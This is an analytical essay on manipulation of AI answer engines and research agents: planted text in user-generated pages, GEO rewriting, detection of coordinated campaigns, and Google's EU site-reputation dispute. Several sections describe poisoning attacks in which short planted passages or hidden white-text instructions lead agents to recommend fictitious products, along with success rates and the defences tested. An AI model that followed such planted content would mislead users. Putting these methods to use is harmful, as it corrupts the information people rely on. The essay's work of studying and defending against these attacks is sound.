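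Rating authors instead of websites would help, though many authors have published too little to be rated. Ratings could also depend on the subject. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) proposes considering whether a source's expertise matches the question, as well as its type. For example, a herbicide maker may be the best authority on how to dilute its spray but a poor one on whether to use it.

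When an engine gives a source the wrong weight, the error does more harm if nobody can see it. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) points out that when two documents conflict, the user normally sees the answer the model chose, but not the disagreement or which source the model followed. If the university reports harm to bees and the maker denies it, the engine can rely on the university and still tell the gardener that the maker disagrees.

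## Can coordinated or manipulative content be detected?

An engine can't discount the herbicide maker's twenty articles unless it can tell that they are connected. Shared mistakes will rarely be enough to show this, because most pages make too few comparable claims. An engine can also check each page's text for signs of manipulation, or check how the accounts behind the pages behave. Text is easier to get because the engine already reads it, but a planted recommendation may read exactly like an honest one.

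### Thirteen words on a popular page

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech tested planted text on deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. They put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The topics included antivirus software, brunch restaurants and cancelling a Comcast subscription. Sites with user-generated content supplied 17% to 23% of the pages the agents retrieved, and the agents retrieved the same few pages repeatedly. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 different product-comparison questions.

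Someone who wants to influence a whole topic may therefore need to alter only one page, without guessing how people will word their questions. To avoid putting false advice on the live web, the researchers wrote software that intercepted the agents' search results. It changed the results only when they included the chosen page, adding about 13 words to that page's short extract. One addition recommended Sol Azteca, a made-up Mexican restaurant near Austin.

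| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent retrieved the altered page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report cited the page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Report named the planted product or business | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Report named it, counting only runs that retrieved the page | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The paper's abstract mistakenly presents the range in the last row, 38% to 51%, as the share of all reports that cited the planted text.

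The attack's success depended heavily on the topic. When the agents retrieved the altered page, they named an invented roadside-assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. For weight-loss supplements, no agent retrieved the altered page, perhaps because health authorities' websites dominate those searches. After moderators of a supplements forum reported that real attacks like this were happening, the researchers ran 460 more questions, adapted from such forums, through Co-STORM. A nonexistent compound appeared in 10% of the reports.

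All three agents used GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, and a current model might be harder to mislead. The researchers also chose the page that each agent had retrieved most often in earlier runs, which an outsider could only estimate. But the attack still worked in less favourable conditions, when they added about 130 words to the very end of full Reddit threads. The agents named the planted item in 30% to 53% of the runs that retrieved one of those threads. The researchers couldn't test commercial agents in this way. User-generated content made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's Deep Research, so their exposure may differ greatly.

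### Blocking sites, screening pages and comparing reports

Zhang and colleagues then tested defences against their own attack. The simplest was to block eight UGC sites, including Reddit and Wikipedia, from Co-STORM's searches. This stops attacks through those sites, but not through an unlisted site such as a small gardening forum. They conclude that blocking makes the reports worse, though the average quality rating fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that the ratings, which came from a language model, mostly reflect how well the agent writes and barely reflect the loss of first-hand experience. That is plausible, but it leaves unknown how much blocking harms the reports.

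A finer-grained approach is to screen each retrieved text. Some attacks on retrieval systems use garbled strings of words, which a filter can catch by their high perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. But in a comparison of 300 extracts containing planted text with 300 ordinary extracts of the same length, the planted text was more fluent. A filter that removes high-perplexity text would therefore discard ordinary people's posts and keep the planted advertising.

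Reversing the filter to remove fluent text wouldn't help much either. Such filters are often scored by AUROC, the probability that the filter ranks a random planted extract as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect filter scores 1. The three fluency measures in the study scored between 0.615 and 0.675, so even the best would misrank about a third of such pairs.

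An engine could instead use a language model to check whether each extract looks planted. Zhang and colleagues calculate that this would add 7% to 11% to the agents' model calls if they checked only UGC, and 33% to 61% if they checked every page. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* lists this among the defences that failed, but Zhang and colleagues report only the extra calls, not how much planted text a model would catch. A capable model might do much better than a fluency filter.

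The last defence was to check the finished report for signs of manipulation. The researchers compared each manipulated report with a clean report on the same question, and found the two more alike than clean reports on the same topic usually are. On a scale where 1 means identical, Co-STORM's manipulated reports scored 0.857 against their clean versions, while pairs of clean reports averaged 0.723. But those pairs answered different questions, which would make them less alike anyway, so a fairer comparison would use two clean reports on the same question. Manipulation would probably still be hard to detect this way, because adding one restaurant to a list of five barely changes a report, and a real engine wouldn't have a clean version to compare it with.

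Planted text can also be subtler than a recommendation. *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection* (2026) studies attackers who can change only one sentence and must keep it non-promotional. A line such as "my neighbour was using Brand X at the time" contains very little that a text filter could detect.

### When every rewrite counts as an attack

In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) report much better results against a different kind of manipulation, in which a GEO method rewrites a whole page to suit an engine's preferences but is supposed to leave the facts unchanged. They took 100 questions with ten web pages each and rewrote one page per question with each of seven methods. They built their defence, GEO Defender, on 12 of the questions and tested it on the other 88, for a total of 616 tests.

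The defence starts by adjusting an ordinary reranker. The reranker's scores for the candidate pages convert into shares that add up to 100%, and a quantity r records how far the adjustment moves each page:

r(page) = log(share after the adjustment ÷ share before it)

If a page's share rises from 10% to 15%, r is about 0.41, and if it falls from 20% to 5%, r is about −1.39. Training makes r lower for a rewritten page than for its original or for another relevant page. A penalty of (r(original) − r(other page))² discourages the reranker from favouring one untouched page over another.

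One language model compares answers that avoided the rewritten page with answers that used it or that rejected too many good pages, and compiles rules about which sources to trust. The model that writes the answer then receives these rules.

The defence reduced the share of answers citing the rewritten page from 50.32% to 6.20% across five language models. Telling the models to watch for manipulated sources reduced it only to 46.98%. With the defence, answers cited 94.12% as many untouched pages as answers written without any attack, compared with 87.80% without the defence. A perplexity filter did no better here than in the Cornell study, flagging 2.4% of the rewritten pages and 4.5% of the untouched ones.

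However, the training treats every rewritten page as an attack. Li and colleagues say that optimization and manipulation "differ in intent rather than mechanism", and their reranker can't detect intent. One of the seven attacks tested works by changing a page's structure, so a reranker that demotes such pages may also demote a university's lawn guide whose only change was clearer headings. The tests included no honest edits, and the 94.12% covers only pages that nobody in the experiment had rewritten, so it doesn't show how the reranker would treat honest edits.

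The measure of success has a similar problem, because any citation of the rewritten page counts as a successful attack. The original may have deserved a citation too, and Li and colleagues don't report how often it was cited. Without the defence, 56% of the rewritten pages ranked in the top five of ten candidates, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The rewriting may therefore have helped less than the attack success rate of 50.32% suggests. If gaming means raising a page above the rank it deserves, a defence should return the page to the rank the original would have had, because ranking it far lower penalises accurate information for its style.

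Li and colleagues could answer that some of these rewrites deserve demotion. They assume that the facts survive rewriting, but in the test with invented brands, the language model made up figures whenever it was told to add statistics. Demoting a page for invented figures is reasonable, but it requires checking the figures, and that check would not penalize the university's headings.

*GEO-Flag* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a fair test because it includes pages that a language model had polished for grammar and phrasing but not optimized for an engine. Many detectors seem to recognise AI writing rather than optimization. For one simple word-counting detector, the false alarm rates on AI-written and human-written pages differed by 56 percentage points. To address this, the researchers trained a detector to raise its score when a GEO method changed a page and to keep the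 score steady when ordinary polishing did. This training reduced the gap for their best detector from 26 points to 11.

The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that are right with the share of optimized pages it catches, was 0.944 out of 1. Flagging every page would have scored 0.770, because most pages in the test were optimized. Even a perfect detector would show only that someone had optimized a page. The university's guide and the herbicide maker's advertisement might both be optimized, and an engine would still have to judge which was accurate.

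### Linking accounts that behave alike

The text of a single page may not reveal that it is part of a campaign. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) argues that individual messages can look organic while coordinated influence appears only across many messages. Detecting it therefore means comparing how different accounts behave.

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a general method for detecting coordinated accounts. An analyst first chooses a trace that unconnected people would rarely have in common, such as a series of images or a sequence of hashtags. Software lists which accounts left which traces and links two accounts if they share more of them than one would expect, then drops the weak links and extracts the clusters that remain connected. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities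 in Social Media* (2021) describes other traces that researchers have used, including replies to the same post and retweets within ten seconds of the original.

The links need weights because unrelated accounts often share popular items. Suppose that among 10,000 gardening accounts, 5,000 have shared a newspaper's article on drought and 5 have shared an obscure page about a spray. A common weighting takes the natural logarithm of the total number of accounts divided by the number that shared the item. The article gets log(10,000 ÷ 5,000), or 0.7, and the obscure page gets log(10,000 ÷ 5), or 7.6. Sharing the obscure page therefore links two accounts much more strongly than sharing the article.

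Pacheco and colleagues tried five versions of this on Twitter. In posts about the 2019 Hong Kong protests, they compared the images accounts posted, kept the strongest 1% of links between accounts, and found three clusters with 315 accounts. One cluster supported the protests and two opposed them. Around the 2018 US midterm elections, they linked accounts that used the same sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day. The largest cluster on one day had 404 accounts, all posting through an app called Backfire Trump, which sent messages to the president about gun deaths. These accounts were certainly coordinated, but the app's name was public and the account owners had presumably chosen to use the app.

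Pacheco and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't establish intent or authenticity. People in a social movement use the same hashtags on purpose, and the share button on a news site can lead thousands of strangers to post identical words. The method would probably also group together owners of a robot mower who all review it in one weekend, or botanists who announce their separate trials on the same day.

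*On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, by Vargas, Emami and Traynor, tested software for detecting covert campaigns. The days when the software most often misclassified politicians as a covert campaign included the day of the 2019 State of the Union address and Britain's Remembrance Sunday. When the software had data on a campaign's earlier activity, 98.5% of its alarms were correct. For campaigns and communities that were new to it, 60.2% were correct.

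An answer engine has less evidence than Twitter had, because it mainly has access to pages and not to what accounts do between posts. But some traces are visible on the open web. After their $14 purchase, Liu and colleagues suggested looking for abrupt changes of topic, near-copies on several platforms, posts published close together, and citations to very new pages on sites where anyone can post. Account age would have been a poor clue, since the vendor hadn't used new accounts. A company such as Baidu, which runs both an engine and a publishing platform, could combine data from both.

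### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags if covert campaigns are rare. Suppose a platform has 10,000 accounts, of which 1% are covertly coordinated. A detector catches 92% of these, about the rate that Tang and colleagues reported for their account rule, and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It then flags 92 of the 100 covert accounts and 198 of the 9,900 others. Only 92 of the 290 flags, or 32%, are right.

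In general, if p is the share of accounts that are covert, c the share of those that the detector catches, and w the share of the others that it wrongly flags, then:

share of flags that are right = pc ÷ (pc + (1 − p)w)

The result depends heavily on p, the share of accounts that are covert. If 30% of the accounts were covert, the same detector would be right about 2,760 of its 2,900 flags, or 95%. A detector that works well on accounts someone has already picked out as suspicious may therefore do badly on a whole platform. Vargas and his co-authors found a similar effect when they made covert campaigns rarer in their tests. The share of alarms that were right fell from 60.2% when a third of the tests involved a covert campaign to 28.3% when a ninth did. Part of that drop may have occurred because the software also had fewer campaigns to learn from.

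False positives can also inflate estimates of how common optimization is. Chu and colleagues ran their detector on 10,095 pages from search results for real users' questions and flagged 898 of them, or 8.9%. If we assume the detector wrongly flags 5% of ordinary pages, about half of those flags are mistakes.

The platform could set a stricter threshold. If its detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of ordinary accounts and still caught 92% of the covert ones, about 90% of its flags would be right. In practice, a stricter threshold usually misses more campaigns. The platform could also require a second kind of evidence, such as near-identical titles in addition to matching posting times. If the second test were as accurate as the first at the original threshold and made unrelated mistakes, the two together would flag about 85 covert accounts and 4 innocent ones, so 96% of the flags would be right.

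But the mistakes are probably related. The mower owners who post on the same weekend may also copy the same suggested title from their forum. If half of the 198 innocent accounts fail the second test too, 99 of them are still flagged alongside the 85 covert ones, and most of the flags are wrong again. Adding more signs of coordination doesn't solve this, because the mower owners really are coordinated. They differ from a covert campaign in being separate people with real experience of the product, and a platform would need evidence of that.

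### How campaigns adapt

Campaigns can also change the behaviour that detectors look for. To measure how much this helps them avoid detection, *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) added artificial campaigns, written by a language model, to real messages from up to 195 public Telegram channels. The team knew exactly which channels were fake, something researchers seldom know about real campaigns.

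Software that looks for identical text found every copy-and-paste campaign, but did no better than chance when each channel reworded the message. A detector based on timing had an AUROC of at least 0.95 when the channels posted within five minutes of one another, but about 0.5 when they spread their posts over six hours. A detector based on shared links worked perfectly when the campaign included a link, but failed when it didn't.

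Comparing the meaning of messages worked much better. It identified campaigns that posted their message four times a day on each channel, even when half of the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. At a threshold that caught 80% of the fake channels, it wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of the real ones. Campaigns were harder to find when each channel posted a vague version of the message once a day in its own style. Catching 80% of those channels meant wrongly flagging 16.6% of the real ones. With 10 fake channels among 195 real ones, that is 8 correct flags and about 32 wrong ones.

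Those errors also varied across political groups. The detector flagged 30% of the channels that Antonakaki and Ioannidis classed as alternative geopolitics, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab ones, and none of the eight Israeli ones. They attribute this to channels that relay the same agencies or echo one another. Some of the groups are small, so the exact rates are unreliable, but a platform that lowered its threshold to catch quiet campaigns could unintentionally silence some political communities far more than others.

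Detection can be worthwhile even if campaigns evade it. A campaign that has to post once a day instead of four times reaches fewer people, or needs more accounts to reach as many. But rewording posts takes almost no effort, so a detector that campaigns can evade just by rewording does little to hinder them.

### Framing a rival

If brands are penalized for planted praise, their rivals have a reason to plant it. At the prices Liu and colleagues found, the herbicide maker could cheaply plant praise for a competitor, and the vendor might not check whom the buyer represented. The vendor that published Tang and colleagues' articles about a fictitious company evidently didn't. A paid article that praises a brand therefore doesn't prove that the brand paid for it.

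Individual accounts can also be made to look coordinated. The method of Pacheco and colleagues links accounts without showing which one copied the other. If forty fake accounts repeat a lawn blogger's every post within a minute, the blogger will appear to be at the centre of a campaign. Recording who posted first would help only a little, because the leader of a real campaign might also post first.

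Something like this happened in one of the five Twitter studies, which linked accounts that had used the same handle, the name after the @ sign. In many clusters, a handle had moved from one account to a central account and later back. Pacheco and colleagues think the central account had hijacked the handle and returned it for a ransom. If so, the software put the hijacker and the victims in the same cluster.

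People whom a campaign has merely persuaded may also look like members of it. Antonakaki and Ioannidis ran simulations in which ordinary channels, played by a language model, picked up a campaign's message and repeated it in their own words. In each of two runs, 15 channels did this, and the detector flagged 11 of them. This is weak evidence, because the detector worked badly in the simulation and flagged more than half of all the ordinary channels. But any method that looks for similar messages has this risk, since a persuaded reader and a hired writer may post the same thing.

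A company can hurt a rival without faking a campaign. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) considers a seller that describes a competitor in its own catalogue entry, under its own name. An AI agent choosing between the two products may believe the description. No coordination detector would flag it, because the seller uses only one account and isn't hiding anything.

None of these studies tested whether a faked campaign could get an innocent company penalised. To defend itself, such a company would at least need to know what it was accused of. One goal of *SCI-Defense* (2026), a proposal for detecting manipulated product listings, is to give a specific reason for each intervention so that sellers can appeal. If the blogger were told that she had posted within a minute of forty other accounts, she could point out that they were copying her. But the same notice would show the organiser of a real campaign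 exactly what to change.

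## Should models or their makers discount coordinated campaigns?

Even if a detector showed that the herbicide maker's twenty articles were connected, the engine's operator would still have to decide what to do about them. Discounting means reducing content's influence on an answer without necessarily removing it. The engine could count the articles as one source or give them almost no weight, and an argument for the milder response doesn't automatically support the harsher one.

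### The case for discounting

The argument is short:

1. Copies of a claim add no evidence for it.
2. Engines may count copies as if they did.
3. Engines can correct for this without judging anyone's viewpoint.
4. So engines should correct for it.

Part of its appeal is that nobody has to establish why the maker published the articles or whether the spray works.

A page adds evidence for a claim only to the extent that its author would have been less likely to publish it if the claim were false. Some copies therefore do add evidence, because some editors check a press release before printing it. A gardening magazine that tests a spray before repeating the maker's claims gives readers more reason to believe them. But the maker's own twenty articles are no more evidence than one of them would be, because the maker would have published all twenty whether or not the claims were true.

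This repair also narrows the conclusion to discounting copies. The argument gives no reason to discount a campaign just because people planned it, since the six botanists who publish separate trials on the same day still provide six pieces of evidence.

Engines might not mistake copies for independent evidence. Shao and colleagues found that two recent models weighed related reports almost perfectly, and Tang and colleagues found that clients with more paid articles weren't named more often. If a model already allows for copying, a second correction will give the copies too little weight. Suppose five sites reprint one report that a spray is harmless, while an equally reliable university reports that it harms bees. A model that recognises the reprints will give the two sides equal weight. But if software has already cut each reprint to a fifth of its normal weight, and the model then treats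 the five as one, the university's report will count five times as much as the reprinted one.

The best reply is that those models did well because researchers told them exactly how the reports were related, and web pages seldom make that clear. An engine can supply the same information by grouping the reprints before the model reads them, so that the correction happens only once. The engine's maker would still have to test this on its own model, since some smaller models ignored a note saying that several articles were reprints.

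The claim that engines can correct for copying without judging viewpoints is harder to defend. An industry association can pay thirty writers to turn one brief into thirty differently worded articles, while a residents' group shares a template. Software that groups similar text will flag the residents' texts but not the association's, even though it ignores what either group wants. The detector tested on Telegram also made far more mistakes about some political groups than about others.

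An engine's operator can at least check for direct bias by taking a network of pages, changing "harms bees" to "doesn't harm bees" throughout, and seeing whether its software still groups them. That test wouldn't reveal the residents' disadvantage, so the operator would also have to compare error rates for different kinds of groups. At most, it can promise a rule that targets conduct rather than viewpoints, much as Meta's policy on coordinated inauthentic behavior does. Unequal errors also do less damage if the correction is mild, as when the residents' pages are merged and their complaint still counts fully as one source.

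Finally, a company that can reduce the influence of copies can reduce the influence of anything else, which someone could take as a reason for engines not to act. But an engine has no neutral option. It already chooses a few pages from dozens, so if it leaves the twenty articles alone, the maker gets twenty chances to be chosen while the university gets one. This is a good reason to remove the advantage the maker gained by repeating itself, but not to give the maker less influence than it would have had with one honest page.

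### The case against

Real movements are often coordinated. Unions, churches and patients' groups agree on wording, pick a date and ask their members to post. Suppose 300 patients report the same side effect of a drug on a form that a patients' group wrote. Their pages look alike, but each describes a separate case, and an engine that merges them reduces 300 cases to one. This mistake would matter most before health authorities had noticed the side effect, when the patients' pages might be the only evidence. To avoid it, software would have to detect that similarly worded pages describe different cases, which is much harder than matching text.

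Discounting coordinated campaigns can also penalize established publishers. The rule that Tang and colleagues used to map the network they studied matched 51 accounts belonging to genuine news outlets that carried sponsored content. An engine that applied the rule automatically would have discounted the outlets' reporting along with the sponsored content.

Errors also matter more when a few companies make them. An engine that discounts a campaign affects everyone who asks, whereas an editor who ignores it affects only one newspaper's readers. Wen and colleagues connect this to "algorithmic monoculture", in which many people rely on one algorithm and so suffer the same distortions at the same time. They also gave seven OpenAI and Gemini models 30 questions and a paraphrase of each. Rewording changed which websites the models cited, and for the Gemini models it did so in every pair. A source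 that disappears under one wording may therefore return under another, but a discount attached to the source itself would apply however people worded the question.

The companies that run these engines have a reason to keep their thresholds secret, just as Google does with its spam rules. But if they do, the patients' group can't find out whether an engine has merged its members' reports, so it can't explain why they shouldn't have been merged.

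Discounting a coordinated campaign is most uncomfortable when the campaign criticises the company that runs the engine. Suppose several hundred people publish essays urging an AI lab to stop training larger models, and most draw on one open letter. The lab's engine might reasonably count them as one source. But the lab's latest product launch probably also led to hundreds of articles that repeat one announcement. If the engine counts those separately, the lab is favouring itself, even though its treatment of the essays looks fair in isolation. Outsiders could detect this only by comparing how the engine treats the lab's publicity with how it treats criticism of the lab.

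In July 2026, the European Commission found that Google Search ranked the company's own services, such as comparison shopping and flights, more favourably than others (*Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026*, 2026), and fined Google €460 million for this (*Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The Commission was also investigating one of Google's spam rules at the time, though this case wasn't about spam.

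### Google's site reputation policy in Europe

The rule concerns pages that benefit from someone else's reputation. In a document published by the UK government, Google explains that it generally assumes a new page on a high-quality site will probably be good too. This assumption helps search engines judge pages that few people have linked to, but it also gives advertisers a reason to rent space on respected sites. Kirkwood (2025), in *Breaking Down the EU’s Investigation into Google’s Search Policy*, quotes Google's example of a dubious payday lender that pays a trusted website to publish its content. A policy introduced in 2024 let Google's staff demote such pages by hand.

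An advertiser needs only one page and one host for this, so the policy isn't aimed at coordinated campaigns. But the lender benefits from a reputation it didn't earn, much as the herbicide maker benefits from seeming to have twenty independent supporters. In both cases, the search company has to decide how much of that benefit to remove.

News publishers objected, as many of them earn money from coupons and product recommendations supplied by partners. ActMeraki, a German media company, complained to the European Commission, and three European publishers' associations raised similar grievances. Kirkwood describes British publishers' experience, citing Richard Reeves, who runs a trade association for them. Google can treat freelancers' work as third-party content, and Reeves says publishers didn't know whether it was tracking their ratio of freelancers to staff. One publisher reportedly dropped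 its outside coupon providers and brought the work in-house as soon as Google announced the policy, but Google penalized it anyway, and its coupon traffic never recovered.

Reeves represents the publishers, so these accounts are one-sided. But they illustrate the problem with secret rules, because the coupon publisher had tried to comply and apparently couldn't tell what it had got wrong. Thomas Höppner, a lawyer for the complainants, alleged, more seriously, that Google had launched its own coupon services directly after penalising its rivals. Google says the policy protects users and the investigation risked rewarding bad actors.

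The Commission opened its investigation in November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. The law requires Google to give businesses fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to its search engine, and to apply the same standard to ranking. SCL's *European Commission launches investigation into potential Digital Markets Act breach by Google* (2025) summarises the Commission's concern that the policy affected a common, legitimate way for publishers to make money. The Commission could fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover if it found a breach, but opening the case didn't mean that Google had broken the law.

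Google tried to settle. The Next Web's *Google offers EU concessions on news-search ranking* (2026) reported in May that Google had proposed changes. On August 28, Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced different treatment for users in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. Google can still demote the offending section of a site elsewhere, but in the EEA it may instead separate that section from the rest of the site so that the section ranks independently over time.

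Suppose a coupon page would score 3 by itself and gains 4 points from the newspaper that hosts it. Separating the page from the newspaper should eventually bring its score down from 7 to 3. A demotion could push it down to 1, below an identical page that had never used the newspaper's reputation. Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, calls separation the "withdrawal of a subsidy", though he notes that the two methods may rank some pages much the same. With the penalties dropped in the EEA, a page can now rank much higher in Berlin than in Boston.

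Google says the separation removes its usual assumption that a page matches the quality of its site. The section doesn't lose the site's ranking signals immediately, and Google says it doesn't count the separation itself against the page. Google also lifted its earlier penalties under this policy for searches in the EEA. Separating those pages isn't automatic, so some may still rank higher for a while because of the site they're on.

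Google made the change even though the publishers hadn't persuaded it. In its announcement, Google repeats its worry that an overbroad reading of the DMA could prevent it from dealing with real threats, and demotion continues outside the EEA, where the DMA doesn't apply. Google and the Commission also disagree about what happened. In Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026), a Commission spokesman welcomed the "repeal" of a policy that had "unfairly penalised publishers", while Google said it remained committed to the policy and had adjusted how it enforces it. The Commission said it would monitor the new approach.

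ITIF's *Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026), from a US think tank critical of the DMA, argues that European users may now see more spam. It appeared within a week of the change, so the claim is a prediction. It's plausible, partly because separation takes time and demotion also deters. A lender has little reason not to try if it risks losing only a benefit it hadn't earned. But demotion can also bury a page that readers would have found useful, and the publishers' complaints suggest that Google couldn't always make clear who deserved to be demoted.

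As with link farms, removing the unearned benefit seems the better default because it does less harm if the reviewer is wrong. The same reasoning supports counting the herbicide maker's articles as one source instead of demoting them.

### The right to appeal

The dispute also led to better ways to challenge a decision. Google's current policy, for example, describes a coupon section that Google would probably leave alone, even though an outside company helps produce it and it runs on different software from the main site. The section discloses its commercial nature, the publisher takes responsibility for it, and readers can reach it from the home page. Such examples help publishers argue their case without giving spammers a numerical threshold to exploit.

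Site owners could already ask Google to reconsider a manual penalty. For websites in the EEA, Google now promises a quick answer and more detailed reasons. A publisher that is still dissatisfied may be able to go to mediation, which Google set up to comply with the DMA's rule on fair access. CEDR, a dispute-resolution organisation, runs the service free of charge for businesses based in the EEA and describes it in *The Google Search Mediation Scheme*.

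The scheme's mediators help the two sides reach a settlement but don't impose one. According to CEDR, a case can go ahead only if Google agrees and issues a code for the application. Eligibility is fairly broad, because Google counts the operators of websites in its index as business users, which might include a botanist with a blog. But the dispute has to concern the applicant's own website. If an engine leaves out a patient's forum post, the patient has no website to complain about, and users who never see the post won't know that anything is missing.

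The DMA's definition of a gatekeeper (European Union, 2022) also covers only companies that the Commission has designated. An AI company without that status could discount the same forum posts and offer no mediation. Answer engines should therefore have an appeal process whether or not a competition law requires one, and it should be open to authors and organised groups as well as site owners.

### How much evidence each response needs

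A mild response needs less evidence than a severe one. Let p be the probability that a group of pages really does have one origin, B the benefit of acting if it does, and C the harm of acting if it doesn't. Acting is worthwhile on average if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or equivalently if:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

Suppose that wrongly merging pages does a quarter as much harm as correctly merging them does good. Merging is then worthwhile if p is above 20%. If wrongly excluding pages does nine times as much harm as correctly excluding them does good, exclusion is worthwhile only if p is above 90%. In the earlier example of a platform with few covert accounts, 32% of the detector's flags were right. With these invented ratios, such a flag would justify merging the pages but not excluding them.

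| Response | Effect on the maker's twenty articles | Evidence it should require | Main harm if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge duplicates | They count as one source | Shared passages, shared mistakes or a common press release | Separate observations count as one |
| Tell the user | The answer mentions what connects them | A connection that readers can check | Readers distrust honest pages |
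| Lower the weight | They count as less than one source | Deception, such as false bylines or invented accounts | An honest group loses influence without knowing it |
| Exclude | The model never receives them | Deception that a person has confirmed, or hidden instructions | Users lose accurate information |

Merging should keep whatever each page adds. If one of fifty newspapers that print a press release also interviews a beekeeper, the interview should count separately. Merging does little in a data void, where the engine ends up with one source instead of twenty but still has no other source that contradicts it.

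How an engine tells the user matters, because some claims need more evidence than others. Anyone can check the statement "These six pages contain the same passage," but "These pages belong to a covert campaign" is an accusation and should require about as much evidence as excluding the pages. Wen and colleagues suggest graded labels and experiments that vary their wording and position. The experiments would measure whether users understand the commercial connection, adjust their trust sensibly, and look for alternatives; a label that only made people distrust everything would fail.

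Counting a group of sources as less than one source is a penalty, and it needs a separate justification, which deterrence provides. If the herbicide maker pays for twenty articles under false names and the engine counts them as one source, the maker has as much influence as if it had published one honest page. Planting articles costs little and sometimes escapes detection, so merging alone gives the maker no reason to stop. A penalty could, but it should fall on the accounts or sites that deceived readers rather than on the brand, since a rival may have paid for the articles to get the brand into trouble.

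Exclusion should cover as little as possible. If a lawn guide contains white text telling the AI to recommend a brand, the engine can remove the instruction and keep the guide. Excluding whole accounts can remove much more than advertising. The accounts that Tang and colleagues analysed had published about 733,000 articles, of which roughly 36% weren't promotional. Most of those were reposted news and corporate announcements, so readers would lose little. Readers would lose far more if an engine removed a newspaper because it runs some sponsored articles.

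### What a model sees and what its maker sees

When a model writes an answer, it has a few pages and perhaps their dates. It can detect that two pages share a passage, or that everyone who calls a spray harmless cites the manufacturer, but not that hundreds of accounts posted the same title last spring. Tang and colleagues therefore conclude that engines also need signals from accounts and platforms.

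The model should therefore rely on what its sources show. It can name who is making each claim, avoid presenting reprints as confirmation, and say when it has few good sources. It shouldn't guess that the authors are secretly connected. Such a guess could change from one run to the next, and a publisher could hardly appeal a decision that left no record. Campaigns could also exploit such guesses. If the herbicide maker publishes a page calling the university's bee research a coordinated smear, the model should treat that as an accusation from an interested party.

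The search provider can do more because it can compare pages across its whole index, see when they appeared, and group likely copies before the model reads them. It can also record the decision, notify the publisher, and correct a mistake for everyone at once. The platforms that host the articles have still more evidence, including when accounts opened and whether several people share a login. A company like Baidu, which is both a search provider and a host, has the most evidence, but it also has a commercial reason to treat its own platform leniently.

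AI labs' published guidance on model behaviour deals mostly with the model's part of this work. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude models should be sceptical of unreliable websites and treat instructions found in documents or search results as information, not as commands. OpenAI's Model Spec took a similar approach to such instructions in its 2025 versions, before the company reorganised it in October 2026. Under those versions, models were also meant to describe significant views fairly, particularly views that reliable sources support. This guidance helps with hidden instructions and obviously poor pages, but it doesn't cover how a model should count twenty respectable-looking pages with one origin.

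Anthropic's constitution addresses part of the conflict of interest. Claude may consider legal, financial or reputational harm that its own behaviour could cause the company, but otherwise Anthropic's interests should get no special weight in how Claude informs or advises people. This commitment is useful, and outsiders can partly test it by asking Claude about Anthropic. But it covers only the model's conduct. If a search filter removed pages critical of Anthropic before they reached Claude, Claude could follow the rule and still give an answer that favoured the company.

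### Letting outsiders check

In a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Wen and colleagues propose several ways to make the selection of sources visible. Users should be able to trace each claim to a passage, and the evidence should come from more than one website. An engine could add a "Why this answer" panel and an "Alternative evidence" button. The button would offer other sets of pages retrieved independently for the same question. Someone who asks about removing clover might then see the beekeepers' pages that the first answer left out.

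Few gardeners would press the button, given how rarely people click the links in AI summaries. But it could help the patients' group, or a journalist, check whether an engine had buried the group's reports. For that, the alternatives should include pages the engine had merged or discounted, with the reason. The proposal doesn't include this, and the reason might have to be general enough not to help spammers.

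Wen and colleagues propose to regulators that engines disclose in broad terms which sources are eligible, how they filter candidates and how they choose citations. Platforms could also give researchers controlled access and aggregate reports on the websites available for retrieval. This could happen in supervised test environments like those the EU's AI Act requires. Companies would not have to publish their exact ranking formulas.

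Wen and colleagues reject the objection that better filters for false and malicious pages will make such governance unnecessary. They reply that commercial influence often works through accurate pages that break no rule, and that a filter for errors wouldn't reveal who paid for those pages or why the engine chose them. Their reply seems right, and it applies equally to the herbicide maker's twenty articles, which were accurate from the start.

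Outsiders can check some of this without the companies' help. Wen and colleagues describe audits in which researchers put a fixed set of questions to several engines every day for two weeks, then weekly, and record the answers and citations. They estimate the cost at $50 to $300. An auditor could include questions about the company that runs each engine and compare how often the engine cites reprints of that company's announcements with how often it cites equally repetitive criticism. A difference wouldn't prove bias, because the announcements might come from more reliable sites. But it would give the critics something specific to ask about, and the company would have to do more than assure them that its rules are neutral.
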